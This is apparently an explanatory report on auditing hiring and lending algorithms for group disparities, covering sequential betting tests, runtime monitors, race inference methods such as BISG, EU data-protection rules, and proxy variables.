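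Some services avoid false alarms by leaving out small groups. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes monitoring software with a minimum group size. On the Adult dataset, a standard set of 32,561 US census records, a minimum of 500 excluded the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo and the 271 recorded as "Other", and the reported gap in favourable decisions fell from 33.0 to 28.8 percentage points. The paper treats the excluded groups as noise, but a rate measured on about 300 people has a standard error of at most 3 points, so noise is not an obvious explanation for the drop. The service would also miss even a very large disparity affecting the excluded groups.

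### Testing by betting

The corrections so far require the auditor to fix the number of tests in advance. A service that runs indefinitely cannot do that, and an auditor who simply keeps testing the accumulated data at the 5% level will eventually find a significant gap in any fair tool. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. It treats the audit as a gambling game against the claim that the tool is fair:

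1. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next two decisions, one from each group, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only past decisions.
3. The auditor multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ × D. For invitations, D is 1 if only the majority applicant was invited, −1 if only the minority applicant was, and 0 if the tool treated both alike.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the auditor stops and reports that the tool is unfair. For an error rate α of 5%, the threshold is 20.

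With a stake of 0.3, for instance, the wealth grows by 30% each time the tool invites only the majority applicant and shrinks by 30% each time it invites only the minority applicant. If the tool is fair, these outcomes are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever stakes the auditor chooses. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the auditor could profit on average from a fair game by stopping at 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, applies to the whole audit, so the auditor can check the wealth daily without adding to the risk of a false alarm.

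If the tool is unfair, a well-chosen stake makes the wealth grow exponentially. In the example, the tool invites only the majority applicant in 32.5% of pairs (0.50 × 0.65) and only the minority applicant in 17.5% (0.50 × 0.35). The best constant stake is 0.3, and the logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by:

0.325 × ln 1.3 + 0.175 × ln 0.7 ≈ 0.023 per pair

Reaching 20 requires the logarithm to grow to 3.0, which takes about 130 pairs, or less than three months of minority applicants. A real auditor has to learn the best stake, so reaching 20 takes longer. Chugg and colleagues use a standard learning rule that starts the stake at zero and moves it in whichever direction would have done better so far.

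They also handle groups that arrive at different rates. The auditor waits until each group has a new decision, then averages any decisions that have accumulated within a group. The chain has about 20 majority applicants for each minority applicant. Averaging their decisions removes most of the majority group's share of the noise, which would roughly halve the number of minority applicants needed.

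For a true gap Δ, Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs is at most of the order of:

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α))

For a gap of 0.15, the formula gives about 300 pairs, but it leaves out a constant factor. With the constants from the researchers' proof, the guaranteed figure is about 43,000 pairs, which would take some 70 years at this chain. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing cases than for planning an audit. The researchers tested models with a gap of 0.034 on credit-default data and 0.09 on census data, and the formula requires nearly nine times as many pairs for the smaller gap.

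Those experiments compared betting with a conventional test applied to successive batches of decisions. Without a correction, the conventional test produced far too many false alarms. The correction halved the permitted error rate with each batch, so the twelfth test would have had to be significant at about 1 in 80,000. This controlled false alarms as long as the model stayed the same, but it made the test slower than betting. When an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps, even the corrected test often exceeded its permitted error rate, while betting stayed within it.

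If an employer is willing to tolerate a small gap, the auditor can subtract that tolerance from each difference and play two games, one for each direction, each with a threshold of 40. The waiting time then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. When the majority rate is 50%, the four-fifths rule amounts to a tolerance of 10 percentage points, so a true gap of 15 points exceeds it by only 5. By the formula, proving that the tool breaks the four-fifths rule then takes more than nine times as many applicants as proving that it has any gap.

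*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares betting and related methods with group-sequential tests, which drug trials use and which schedule interim looks at the data in advance. The group-sequential tests have more power when there are few looks, but less under continuous monitoring. A service that only ever issues four quarterly reports could reasonably use a group-sequential test.

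### Betting on many groups at once

An auditor who can check the results at any time still has to correct for testing many groups, because testing 20 groups at once gives 20 chances to find a disparity by luck. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) makes the same point about particle physics, where researchers search many energy ranges for a signal. The guarantee covers repeated looks over time but not a search across many ranges.

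*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of doing this. The Bonferroni version multiplies the threshold by the number of games, so 20 games raise it from 20 to 400. Since wealth grows exponentially and 400 is 20 squared, a single biased comparison takes about twice as long to detect. This loss is much smaller than in the monthly tests.

The auditor can instead average the wealth across all the games and stop when the average reaches 20. The average is never less than the largest wealth divided by 20, so this is never slower than Bonferroni, and it is faster when several comparisons are biased. It remains valid even if the groups overlap. Multiplying the wealths together is faster still when most comparisons are biased, but it requires the comparisons to be independent. Multiplying also works badly when only one comparison is biased,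 because the wealth in the other games tends to shrink. Bharti and colleagues combine averaging and multiplying in one test that does well whether few or most comparisons are biased. An alarm from any test that pools the games means only that at least one comparison is biased, so the auditor still has to find out which.

Chugg and colleagues run fewer games by comparing each group only with the next one in a list, so the order of the list strongly affects how long it takes to detect a disparity. If six groups have invitation rates 3 points apart and the auditor lists them in order of rate, the first and last differ by 15 points, but each game compares two groups only 3 points apart. Detecting a 3-point gap takes at least 25 times as long as detecting a 15-point gap.

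### A sequential audit that can also clear a tool

The betting test can show that a tool is unfair but not that it is fair. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that can reach either conclusion. The auditor submits cases to the model one at a time and, after each answer, calculates the probability of all the answers so far under two pairs of selection rates: the best-fitting pair that differ by more than the tolerance, and the best-fitting pair that differ by no more than the tolerance. The test statistic is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

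The auditor reports a violation when the statistic reaches 2.77, meaning the answers are 16 times as likely under a violation as under compliance. If the statistic falls to −1.56, the auditor reports compliance. If it reaches neither limit, the audit ends as inconclusive after 4,000 queries or when the cases run out. The two limits come from a classical formula for error rates of 5% and 20%. That formula assumes two fixed hypotheses, but the auditor picks the best-fitting rates after seeing the answers, so Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that the audit achieves those error rates exactly.

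They tried it on models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, using data from the Adult dataset and a 2018 census survey of California. Sex was the protected attribute, and the tolerance was 5 points. The table compares results for the better-trained of their two main models, over 20 runs, with those of a conventional test that used every available query, up to 4,000.

| Data and measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Correct | Inconclusive | Conventional test correct |
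|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rates | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| California, selection rates | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 30% | 95% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The sequential audit works very well when the gap is far above the tolerance. Close to the tolerance, it usually saves some queries but often reaches no verdict. The averages understate the number of queries a verdict needs because they include inconclusive runs that stopped at the limit. The audit reached few wrong verdicts. The worst case was the other model on the California data, where two of the 20 runs reported an equal opportunity violation that did not exist.

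When the auditor could see the model's internal scores, before the software turned them into yes-or-no decisions, audits of selection rates in California took an average of 708 queries instead of 2,349. But the auditor was then comparing average scores instead of decisions, and two groups can differ in one but not the other. For equal opportunity, the same access made the California audits less conclusive.

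The time needed to reach these counts also depends on the type of audit. An auditor may be able to send software a few thousand queries in an afternoon, but a chain with 50 minority applicants a month would need years to collect as many live decisions.

### Monitors that report a running estimate

A client may want to know not only whether a gap exists but how large it is at any moment. Computer scientists have adapted runtime monitors, which check software while it operates, to give a confidence interval for the gap after every decision. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) distinguishes two guarantees such a monitor can offer. A pointwise 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one moment, but over a year of updates it may well be wrong at some point. A uniform 95% interval must be wider, because it has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every update without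 exception.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both the pointwise and the uniform interval. With these formulas, after 600 pairs of decisions, a year's worth at the chain, the pointwise interval extends about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate and the uniform one about 24. The pointwise interval needs about 330 pairs to separate a 15-point gap from zero, while the uniform one needs about 1,600, which would take the chain more than two and a half years to collect. The intervals are wide partly because the formulas use only the range of each difference, −1 to 1, and not the actual selection rates.

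The formulas assume that the system doesn't change and that the monitor can observe every relevant state. If some states are hidden, such as applicants' credit scores, the system must also have settled into a steady pattern, and the monitor needs an upper limit on how long the starting point affects the system. In a simulated lending example with 171 hidden states, the interval still covered every possible value after about 700 million steps. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that reducing the error in the difference in approval rates to 0.1 would take about 10¹² observations. They attribute this to a very conservative limit and the way their method handles division, but no lender could use the monitor in this form.

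*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier monitor that follows the effects of decisions on people. Its example is a bank whose loans change customers' credit scores, since repaying raises a score and defaulting lowers it. The monitor tracks the difference in average score between two groups after each loan. The researchers suggest it for third-party watchdogs because it needs no knowledge of how the bank decides. However, it must observe each applicant's group, score, decision and repayment, and it needs a "change function" that gives the exact effect of each repayment or default on the group's average. This function is easy to specify in a simulation where a default lowers a score by one point, but real credit-scoring companies do not publish one. The monitor's intervals are also only pointwise.

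A monitor that runs for years will eventually raise a false alarm, so another approach is to control how often this happens. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, uses CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control. The monitor keeps a running total of each new gap minus an allowance, resets the total to zero if it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The researchers judge the method by the average time to a false alarm on an unchanged system and by the delay in detecting a real change. They describe their use of it as an initial probe.

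By the first of these standards, the monthly four-fifths check on 50 minority applicants takes about 17 months on average to raise a false alarm. The probability of a false alarm in the first year is 52%, but a client could easily take the 17-month average to mean that one is unlikely.

### Choosing the most informative queries

An auditor who can submit test cases can choose them, and some are much more informative than others. Suppose the auditor knows that a tool invites everyone above some cut-off on a test scored from 0 to 100, but not what the cut-off is. The auditor can find it in about seven queries by always testing the middle of the remaining range, and can then work out the selection rate of every group in a pool of applicants without further queries. It would take thousands of random queries to get similar precision.

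Real models are more complicated, so the auditor can only narrow down the possibilities. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does this for language models that score text, for example by rating how toxic a comment is. After each round of answers, the software calculates the largest and smallest disparity consistent with them, then picks the queries expected to bring those two limits closest together. The auditor sets a target, such as an estimate within 0.02 of the true disparity, and a maximum number of queries, such as 1,000. The method needs the correct label and the group for every case, which auditors of hiring tools often lack.

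An auditor who narrows down the possibilities far enough has in effect copied the model, which a company may refuse to allow. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, propose an audit that reveals less. The auditor submits one person from each group together, and the company returns only the differences between the decisions. If the answer for a man and a woman is 0, the auditor knows that the model treated them alike but not whether it accepted or rejected them.

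Ajarra and Basu prove that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. With random sampling it grows with 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many queries instead of twice as many. Their bound also grows with the complexity of the family of models to which the tool might belong, and the auditor has to know that family in advance. An auditor can realistically know it for a simple scoring formula, where the reduction in queries could be large. For a large neural network, the complexity term may be so large that random sampling needs fewer queries.

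Both methods also need a pool of cases that resembles the people the tool will be used on. They do not shorten the wait for evidence about live decisions, because the auditor cannot choose who applies.

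## Estimating group membership when it was not recorded

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the auditor knew each applicant's group, but often nobody recorded it. The auditor then has to ask people, get the information from someone who already has it, or estimate it from details such as a name and address. Estimation is cheap and covers nearly everyone, but its errors can make a disparity look several times larger or smaller than it is.

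### Why the information is missing

US lenders must not discriminate by race, yet federal rules generally bar them from asking applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans about their race. Lenders may invite applicants to volunteer the information, but only for compliance checks, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018). Mortgages are the exception, because a separate law requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race.

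US health insurers also lack these records for most of their members. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, attribute this to the cost of collecting them and to people's fear that their answers will lead to discrimination. The same fear affects questions about religion and disability. For example, a job applicant whose disability is not visible has reason to leave the question blank.

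### Asking people, or finding someone who knows

Researchers judge every other method against self-reported answers. But the people who respond may differ from those who don't, as the supermarket chain's questionnaire showed.

An auditor can draw a random sample of people from the log and follow up with them to get answers, rather than asking everyone and accepting whatever responses come back. With 200 answers from each group and invitation rates of 50% and 35%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the gap, which is narrow enough to detect a 15-point gap. But if a minority makes up 5% of applicants, the auditor has to reach 4,000 people to find 200 of its members. Even with follow-up, the people who refuse may differ from those who answer.

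A trusted third party may already have records of people's group membership. The client sends its decisions to the third party, which matches them with those records and returns only the selection rate for each group. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) consider this approach more transparent and statistically reliable in many cases than inferring group membership, and they cite UK government work in favour of it. The practical obstacle is that such a third party must exist and hold records on the same people.

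Inferring group membership requires no such body, and regulators have relied on it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated borrowers' race in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank in 2013. Critics questioned whether estimates could support penalties of that size. Xin and colleagues report that Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and New York's guidance to insurers nevertheless allow for inference.

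### How BISG estimates race

The bureau used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two tables from the US census. One gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname, and the other shows where members of each racial group live.

Write r for a racial group, s for a surname and g for a place. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person with that surname in that place belongs to the group:

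P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The census does not publish P(g | r, s), the share of people with a given race and surname who live in a given place. BISG therefore assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place are unrelated, so that P(g | r) can replace it. The denominator is the same for every group, so it is enough to multiply the two known figures for each group and divide by their total:

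P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The sum covers all the groups r′. Here is the calculation for one applicant, with invented figures:

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with her surname | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Residents of her ZIP code per 100,000 members of the group nationally | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Product | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Product divided by the total of 5.3 | 75% | 21% | 4% |

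Her surname alone suggests that she is white, but her address makes it much more likely that she is Black. A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by a third figure, for her first name.

The independence assumption is often wrong. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives who share a surname may live near each other. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, add that Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese families, all of whom BISG treats as Asian, tend to have different surnames and live in different places.

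### Cut-offs and weights

The auditor must then combine these probabilities with the tool's decisions. With a 50% cut-off, the applicant in the table counts only as Black. With weighting, she counts as 0.75 of a Black applicant, 0.21 of a white applicant and 0.04 of an applicant from another group, and the decision about her is divided in the same proportions.

Chen and colleagues use invented examples to show how much this choice matters. A rich neighbourhood has 70 loan applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live and, using the cut-off, assigns everyone in the rich neighbourhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B. The first two lenders below are theirs, and the third is added here.

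| Lender's approvals | True gap (A minus B) | Gap with 50% cut-off | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor area | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: 70% of A, 80% of B; poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Both areas: 60% of A, 40% of B | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Using a cut-off to assign people to groups effectively compares neighbourhoods instead of groups. It overstates the gap in approval rates between groups when neighbourhoods have very different approval rates, and understates it when the real difference is between groups within the same neighbourhood.

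Weighting goes wrong only when a lender treats neighbours from the two groups differently. Chen and colleagues prove that the error in a group's estimated rate is:

−(average covariance, within neighbourhoods, between membership of the group and approval) / (the group's share of applicants)

For group A and the third lender, the covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.042 in each neighbourhood. Dividing this by A's share of all applicants, which is one half, gives an error of 8.4 points, so the estimate for A is 51.6% instead of 60%. Group B's estimate is 8.4 points too high, so the estimated gap is only about 3 points. Weighting can therefore hide most of a disparity caused by treating neighbours of different races unequally, which is the kind an auditor would most want to find.

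The true gap does not always lie between the two methods' estimates. It did in Chen and colleagues' study of about 17 million US mortgage applications, which recorded applicants' actual race. When the census tract (a small neighbourhood) was the only clue to race, the cut-off overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. But among the invented lenders, the second's true gap is smaller than both estimates, and the third's is larger than both.

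The result also depends on the cut-off. When the researchers raised it from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants they could not classify rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew. They warn against concluding that a low cut-off is better, because its smaller error came from two errors that happened to offset each other. Meta's monitoring of housing advertisements, covered in a later section, also uses BISG and is sensitive to the cut-off.

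In principle, an auditor could remove the error from weighting by estimating race from every input that the model uses. People with the same inputs get the same decision whatever their race, so the covariance would be zero. But no census table gives racial make-up by credit score or years of experience. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a correction called BIRDiE, which instead assumes that the decision is unrelated to surname among people of the same race, place and other recorded characteristics.

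### Who gets the wrong label

BISG has an overall error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records, according to *STRATA* (2025). The errors are uneven across racial groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that BISG with a cut-off undercounts Black people by about 19% and overcounts white people by 16%.

Xin and colleagues measured the effect on an audit of car insurance. They matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had reported their race, with the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then assigned each voter the most probable race under BIFSG. The method labelled 32% of Black voters white, and 22% of the people it labelled Black were white.

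Mixing groups in this way should shrink the gap between them. Xin and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would have reduced the extra premium for Black drivers from $2.66 to $1.71 a month, but the audit with inferred race gave $3.42. BIFSG is more likely to label people Black if they live in mostly Black ZIP codes, and premiums were higher there, so the "Black" group contained too many people from those ZIP codes. The audit understated the extra premium for Asian drivers ($1.77 instead of $2.04) and Hispanic drivers ($3.32 instead of $3.55).

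An audit that infers race can report a small margin of error even when its estimate of the disparity is wrong. In simulations, *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that uncertainty about individuals' race generally adds little to the variance of the estimated disparity.

Surname methods also work less well for some women. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter records from six states and found that BIFSG correctly classified 55.2% of Asian women but 64.8% of Asian men, and 79.0% of Hispanic women but 85.8% of Hispanic men. It was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men. Much of the lower accuracy for Asian and Hispanic women comes from women who take the surname of a husband of another race. North Carolina's old voter files contain many of these women's previous surnames,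 and using them raised accuracy from 10.9% to 50.6% for the Hispanic women in this group and from 13.5% to 40.1% for the Asian women.

Dasanaike gives a formula for the resulting error in a weighted estimate, leaving aside women of other races whom the method counts as part of the group. Suppose that 13% of Asian women have such a surname, close to the figure in the study. Suppose also that BIFSG gives them an average probability of 0.1 of being Asian, compared with 0.7 for other Asian women, and that a hiring tool's invitation rates for these two sets of women differ by 10 points. The error is:

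0.13 × 0.87 × (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.13 × 0.1 + 0.87 × 0.7) × 10 ≈ 1.1 points

An auditor looking for a 15-point gap can tolerate that, but it matters more when the gap is small. When Dasanaike corrected the surnames in a national study of voter turnout, the estimated gap between Asian men and women more than tripled.

### Newer ways to infer group membership

The latest census table, released in April 2026, lists 156,620 surnames, but about 10% of the population have a surname too rare to appear in it. BISG relies on place alone for these people. Dasanaike and Imai report that 16% to 18% of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters.

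Their solution, eBISG, uses a language model to convert names into lists of numbers, so that similar names get similar numbers. A neural network learns from the listed names and then estimates race for the unlisted ones. The best version uses full names and was trained on two million voters in four other southern states. For North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it reduced the average error in the estimated Hispanic share of a census tract from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0. In Florida, which has more Hispanic voters than the training states, the error fell only from 8.1 to 5.3. Across all North Carolina voters, the error fell less, from 4.5 to 4.0, because most surnames were already on the list.

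General-purpose language models can also guess a person's group directly. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, reports accuracy of up to 84.7%, against 68.2% for BISG, on samples of voters balanced across groups. The 68.2% is consistent with BISG's better score for Florida as a whole, because the white majority has less influence on the score in a balanced sample than in the full voter rolls. But a model that returns one label per person has the same problems as a cut-off. Models also refuse to classify some names, and *Who Gets Counted?* warns that high accuracy on the rest is weak evidence of accuracy on the whole sample if the refusals are concentrated among difficult names or particular groups.

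BISG needs tables that exist for only a few broad racial groups and hardly any countries besides the United States. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces them with lists of names typical of each group. Language models need no table, and in Dasanaike's tests they correctly identified Lebanese voters' religious sect 64.3% of the time. None of these methods helps with disability, because names reveal practically nothing about it, so the auditor has to ask people or find an organisation that has this information.

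### What the totals can still rule out

An auditor who distrusts these estimates can work out which gaps are compatible with the known totals. Consider the second lender in the earlier table. Its rich neighbourhood had 70 applicants from group A, 30 from group B and 73 approvals. Group A can have received at most 70 of those approvals. It must have received at least 43, because group B had only 30 people who could take the others. In general, for a neighbourhood with n applicants, of whom n_A belong to group A:

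max(0, n_A + approvals − n) ≤ approvals for group A ≤ min(n_A, approvals)

The poor neighbourhood had 30 applicants from group A and 27 approvals, so group A received between 0 and 27 approvals there. In total, group A received between 43 and 97 of the lender's 100 approvals, and group B received the rest. Each group has 100 applicants, so the gap is between −14 and +94 points. That range includes the true gap of 10 points, but it also includes zero. The calculation requires only totals for each neighbourhood, which a client can supply without releasing any individual's record.

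Kallus and colleagues prove that these limits are the tightest possible for two groups without further assumptions. More data of the same kind would not narrow them if the percentages stayed the same. The range shrinks to a single figure only if, in every neighbourhood, either all applicants belong to one group or all get the same decision. The first lender meets this condition because it approved everyone in one area and nobody in the other, so both limits equal its true gap of 40 points.

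A test of the method on 14,903 mortgage applications used county and income as clues to race. The ranges of possible disparity were wide and included zero, and using income as well as county barely narrowed them. BISG might have done better, but it needs surnames, which the public data didn't include.

A second study, of an algorithm that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, had much stronger clues to patients' race. It used genetic variants that are closely related to both race and the right dose. The limits clearly showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. The direction of the difference between white and Black patients remained unclear.

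A wide range frustrates a client who wants a single number, but it is a good reason to pay for a survey. Even a small random sample links race directly to decisions, which a larger set of neighbourhood totals can't do.

### The privacy objection

People who leave the race question blank may not want anyone to guess their race. A stored guess can leak, and an employer could use it to discriminate. The person may never learn that the guess exists, let alone have a chance to correct it.

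Defenders of inference can reply that an audit needs totals for each group, not a permanent label on each person. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) takes this further with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. Weighted estimates suit this technique because they consist mainly of multiplication and addition.

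This addresses the danger of leaks and misuse well, but the people affected still have not consented. Going ahead without their consent is justified only if undetected discrimination would harm them more than estimating their group membership would. That argument is stronger for weighted totals, which the auditor can compute and then discard, than for a file of individual labels.

### EU rules on sensitive data

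EU law accepts a version of that argument. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so an auditor can compare men and women without an exemption. One exemption, in Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for it.

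Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally provided this exemption only for providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many hiring and credit-scoring tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and inserted a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer that uses a hiring tool, not just the tool's provider, can now rely on the exemption.

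The processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but legislators restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had recommended this in a joint opinion in January 2026, as the National Law Review reports. Article 4a also sets six conditions:

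- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
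- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by other parties is awkward for third-party auditors, because Article 4a is addressed to providers and deployers and does not specify whether an auditor under contract to one of them counts as another party. A cautious auditor would run its software on the client's computers and send out only totals. The deletion rule also complicates continuous audits, because an auditor who wants to check next year whether a corrected gap has returned may need to collect the data again. The article does not mention inferred data either, and an auditor would be unwise to assume that an estimate of someone's ethnicity falls outside the rules.

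Article 4a is only a permission for deployers and for providers of systems that are not high-risk. It states that it does not oblige them to look for bias, so it does not require an employer without ethnicity records to start collecting them.

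## How proxy variables carry bias into a model that never sees race or sex

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants in one postcode and 40% in another, and treats everyone within a postcode alike. In group A, 80% of applicants live in the first postcode and 20% in the second. In group B it is the other way round. The approval rates are then:

Group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

Group B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

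The impact ratio is 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule, although the lender's model is never given anyone's group. The postcode is a proxy variable, an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Auditors use that information to estimate race, as the previous section described, and a model can learn to use it without anyone intending it to. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that deleting race from the data doesn't work because other inputs contain the same information.

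Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. An input has proxy capacity if it can predict the protected attribute. Proxy use means that the input also influences the model's decisions. For example, a photograph usually reveals skin colour, but a model that takes photographs as input may or may not use skin colour in its decisions.

### Testing one input at a time

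The simplest way to test whether an input can act as a proxy is to measure how well it predicts a person's group. For example, if groups A and B are the same size, guessing from the postcode might be right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Auditors often summarise this relationship with a correlation or with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

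These measures average over everyone, so they can miss a single value that reveals a person's group. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines the Adult census records, which list each person's relationship to the householder. The mutual information between that relationship and sex was only 0.27, on a scale where 1 means the two are interchangeable. Yet almost everyone recorded as "Husband" was male, and almost everyone recorded as "Wife" was female.

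Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a more extreme case, in which members of a group cluster in one narrow range of an input. The group made up 20% of the population and about 91% of the people in that range, but the correlation between the input and group membership was 0.02. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, whose monitor found disparities without close proxies, as a later section describes.

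Sharma's alternative is to divide an input into ranges and look for the one with the highest share of group members. The test flags the input if that share reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times more common the range must be among group members than among everyone else. With B = 19 and a group that makes up 20% of applicants, the threshold is 83%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups, because it corresponds to B = 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants but B = 614 for one that makes up 3%.

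The result depends heavily on B. In the opening example, the first postcode is four times as common in group A as in group B, so the test flags it at B = 3 and clears it at B = 19. Sharma uses both values as illustrations and leaves the choice to the lender. A lender that chose 19 would clear the input responsible for an impact ratio of 0.72. Sharma suggests using inputs that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points. This makes decisions more consistent but also carries any mistakes in those earlier reviews into the test.

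An association found in a small range may be due to chance. All 23 people from Laos in the Adult data, for example, are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Sharma therefore recommends a confidence interval and a correction for having searched many ranges.

### Weak signals in combination

A model could have 25 yes-or-no inputs, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and unrelated to one another within each group. Guessing a person's group from any one input is right 60% of the time. Each input is only 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other, so all 25 pass Sharma's test even at B = 3. But guessing group A when most of the 25 are true, and group B otherwise, is right 85% of the time. With 101 such inputs, the same method is right 98% of the time.

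Some inputs reveal almost nothing about a protected trait until a model combines them. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that began admitting girls. Years later, having attended the school reveals little about a person's sex, and neither does being over a certain age. Together, the two facts may identify men, because older alumni attended before the school admitted girls. Tschantz notes that the language people speak at home is a much better indicator of whether they are immigrants when combined with the country they live in.

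To find combinations of inputs that act as a proxy, an auditor can train a second model to predict a person's group from all the inputs, then test it on people whose records were not used to train it. The second model has to be at least as flexible as the lender's because, as Tschantz points out, a model that can only add up its inputs may be unable to construct a proxy that depends on multiplying two of them. The auditor should also use data on the lender's own applicants, since an association may be strong across a country but absent in one region.

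The bigger difficulty is that this test nearly always comes back positive. According to *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a large enough set of inputs can be expected to predict any protected class. A positive result shows only that the model could discriminate by proxy, which is true of most models with many inputs.

Another approach is to list the suspected proxies, neutralise them in each application and see whether the decision changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* describes software that does this with two queries per decision. Every flag comes with a decision that changed, but the method misses any proxy that is not on the list.

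A list of proxy variables is of little help with medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, but the researchers could not trace this ability to obvious candidates such as body mass index. Their finding did not establish whether models use this ability when diagnosing disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that models use demographic shortcuts in diagnosis. Correcting for the shortcuts closed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings.

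### How much of the gap an input produces

For a model that adds up its inputs, an input's contribution to the gap in average scores is its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages. The same arithmetic works for the lender's approval rates. Living in the first postcode raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, and 80% of group A live there compared with 20% of group B:

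30 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 18 points

That is the whole gap between 64% and 46%. For a more complicated model, the auditor can give each applicant a postcode drawn at random from the whole pool, keep the other inputs the same, score everyone again and measure how much the gap shrinks.

Changing one input while holding the others fixed can understate its influence if it also affects other inputs. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Changing only the subject barely changes the score. But if studying computer science leads people to gain more years of programming experience, the subject has a large indirect effect on the score. An auditor needs to report whether a measure of influence includes such indirect effects.

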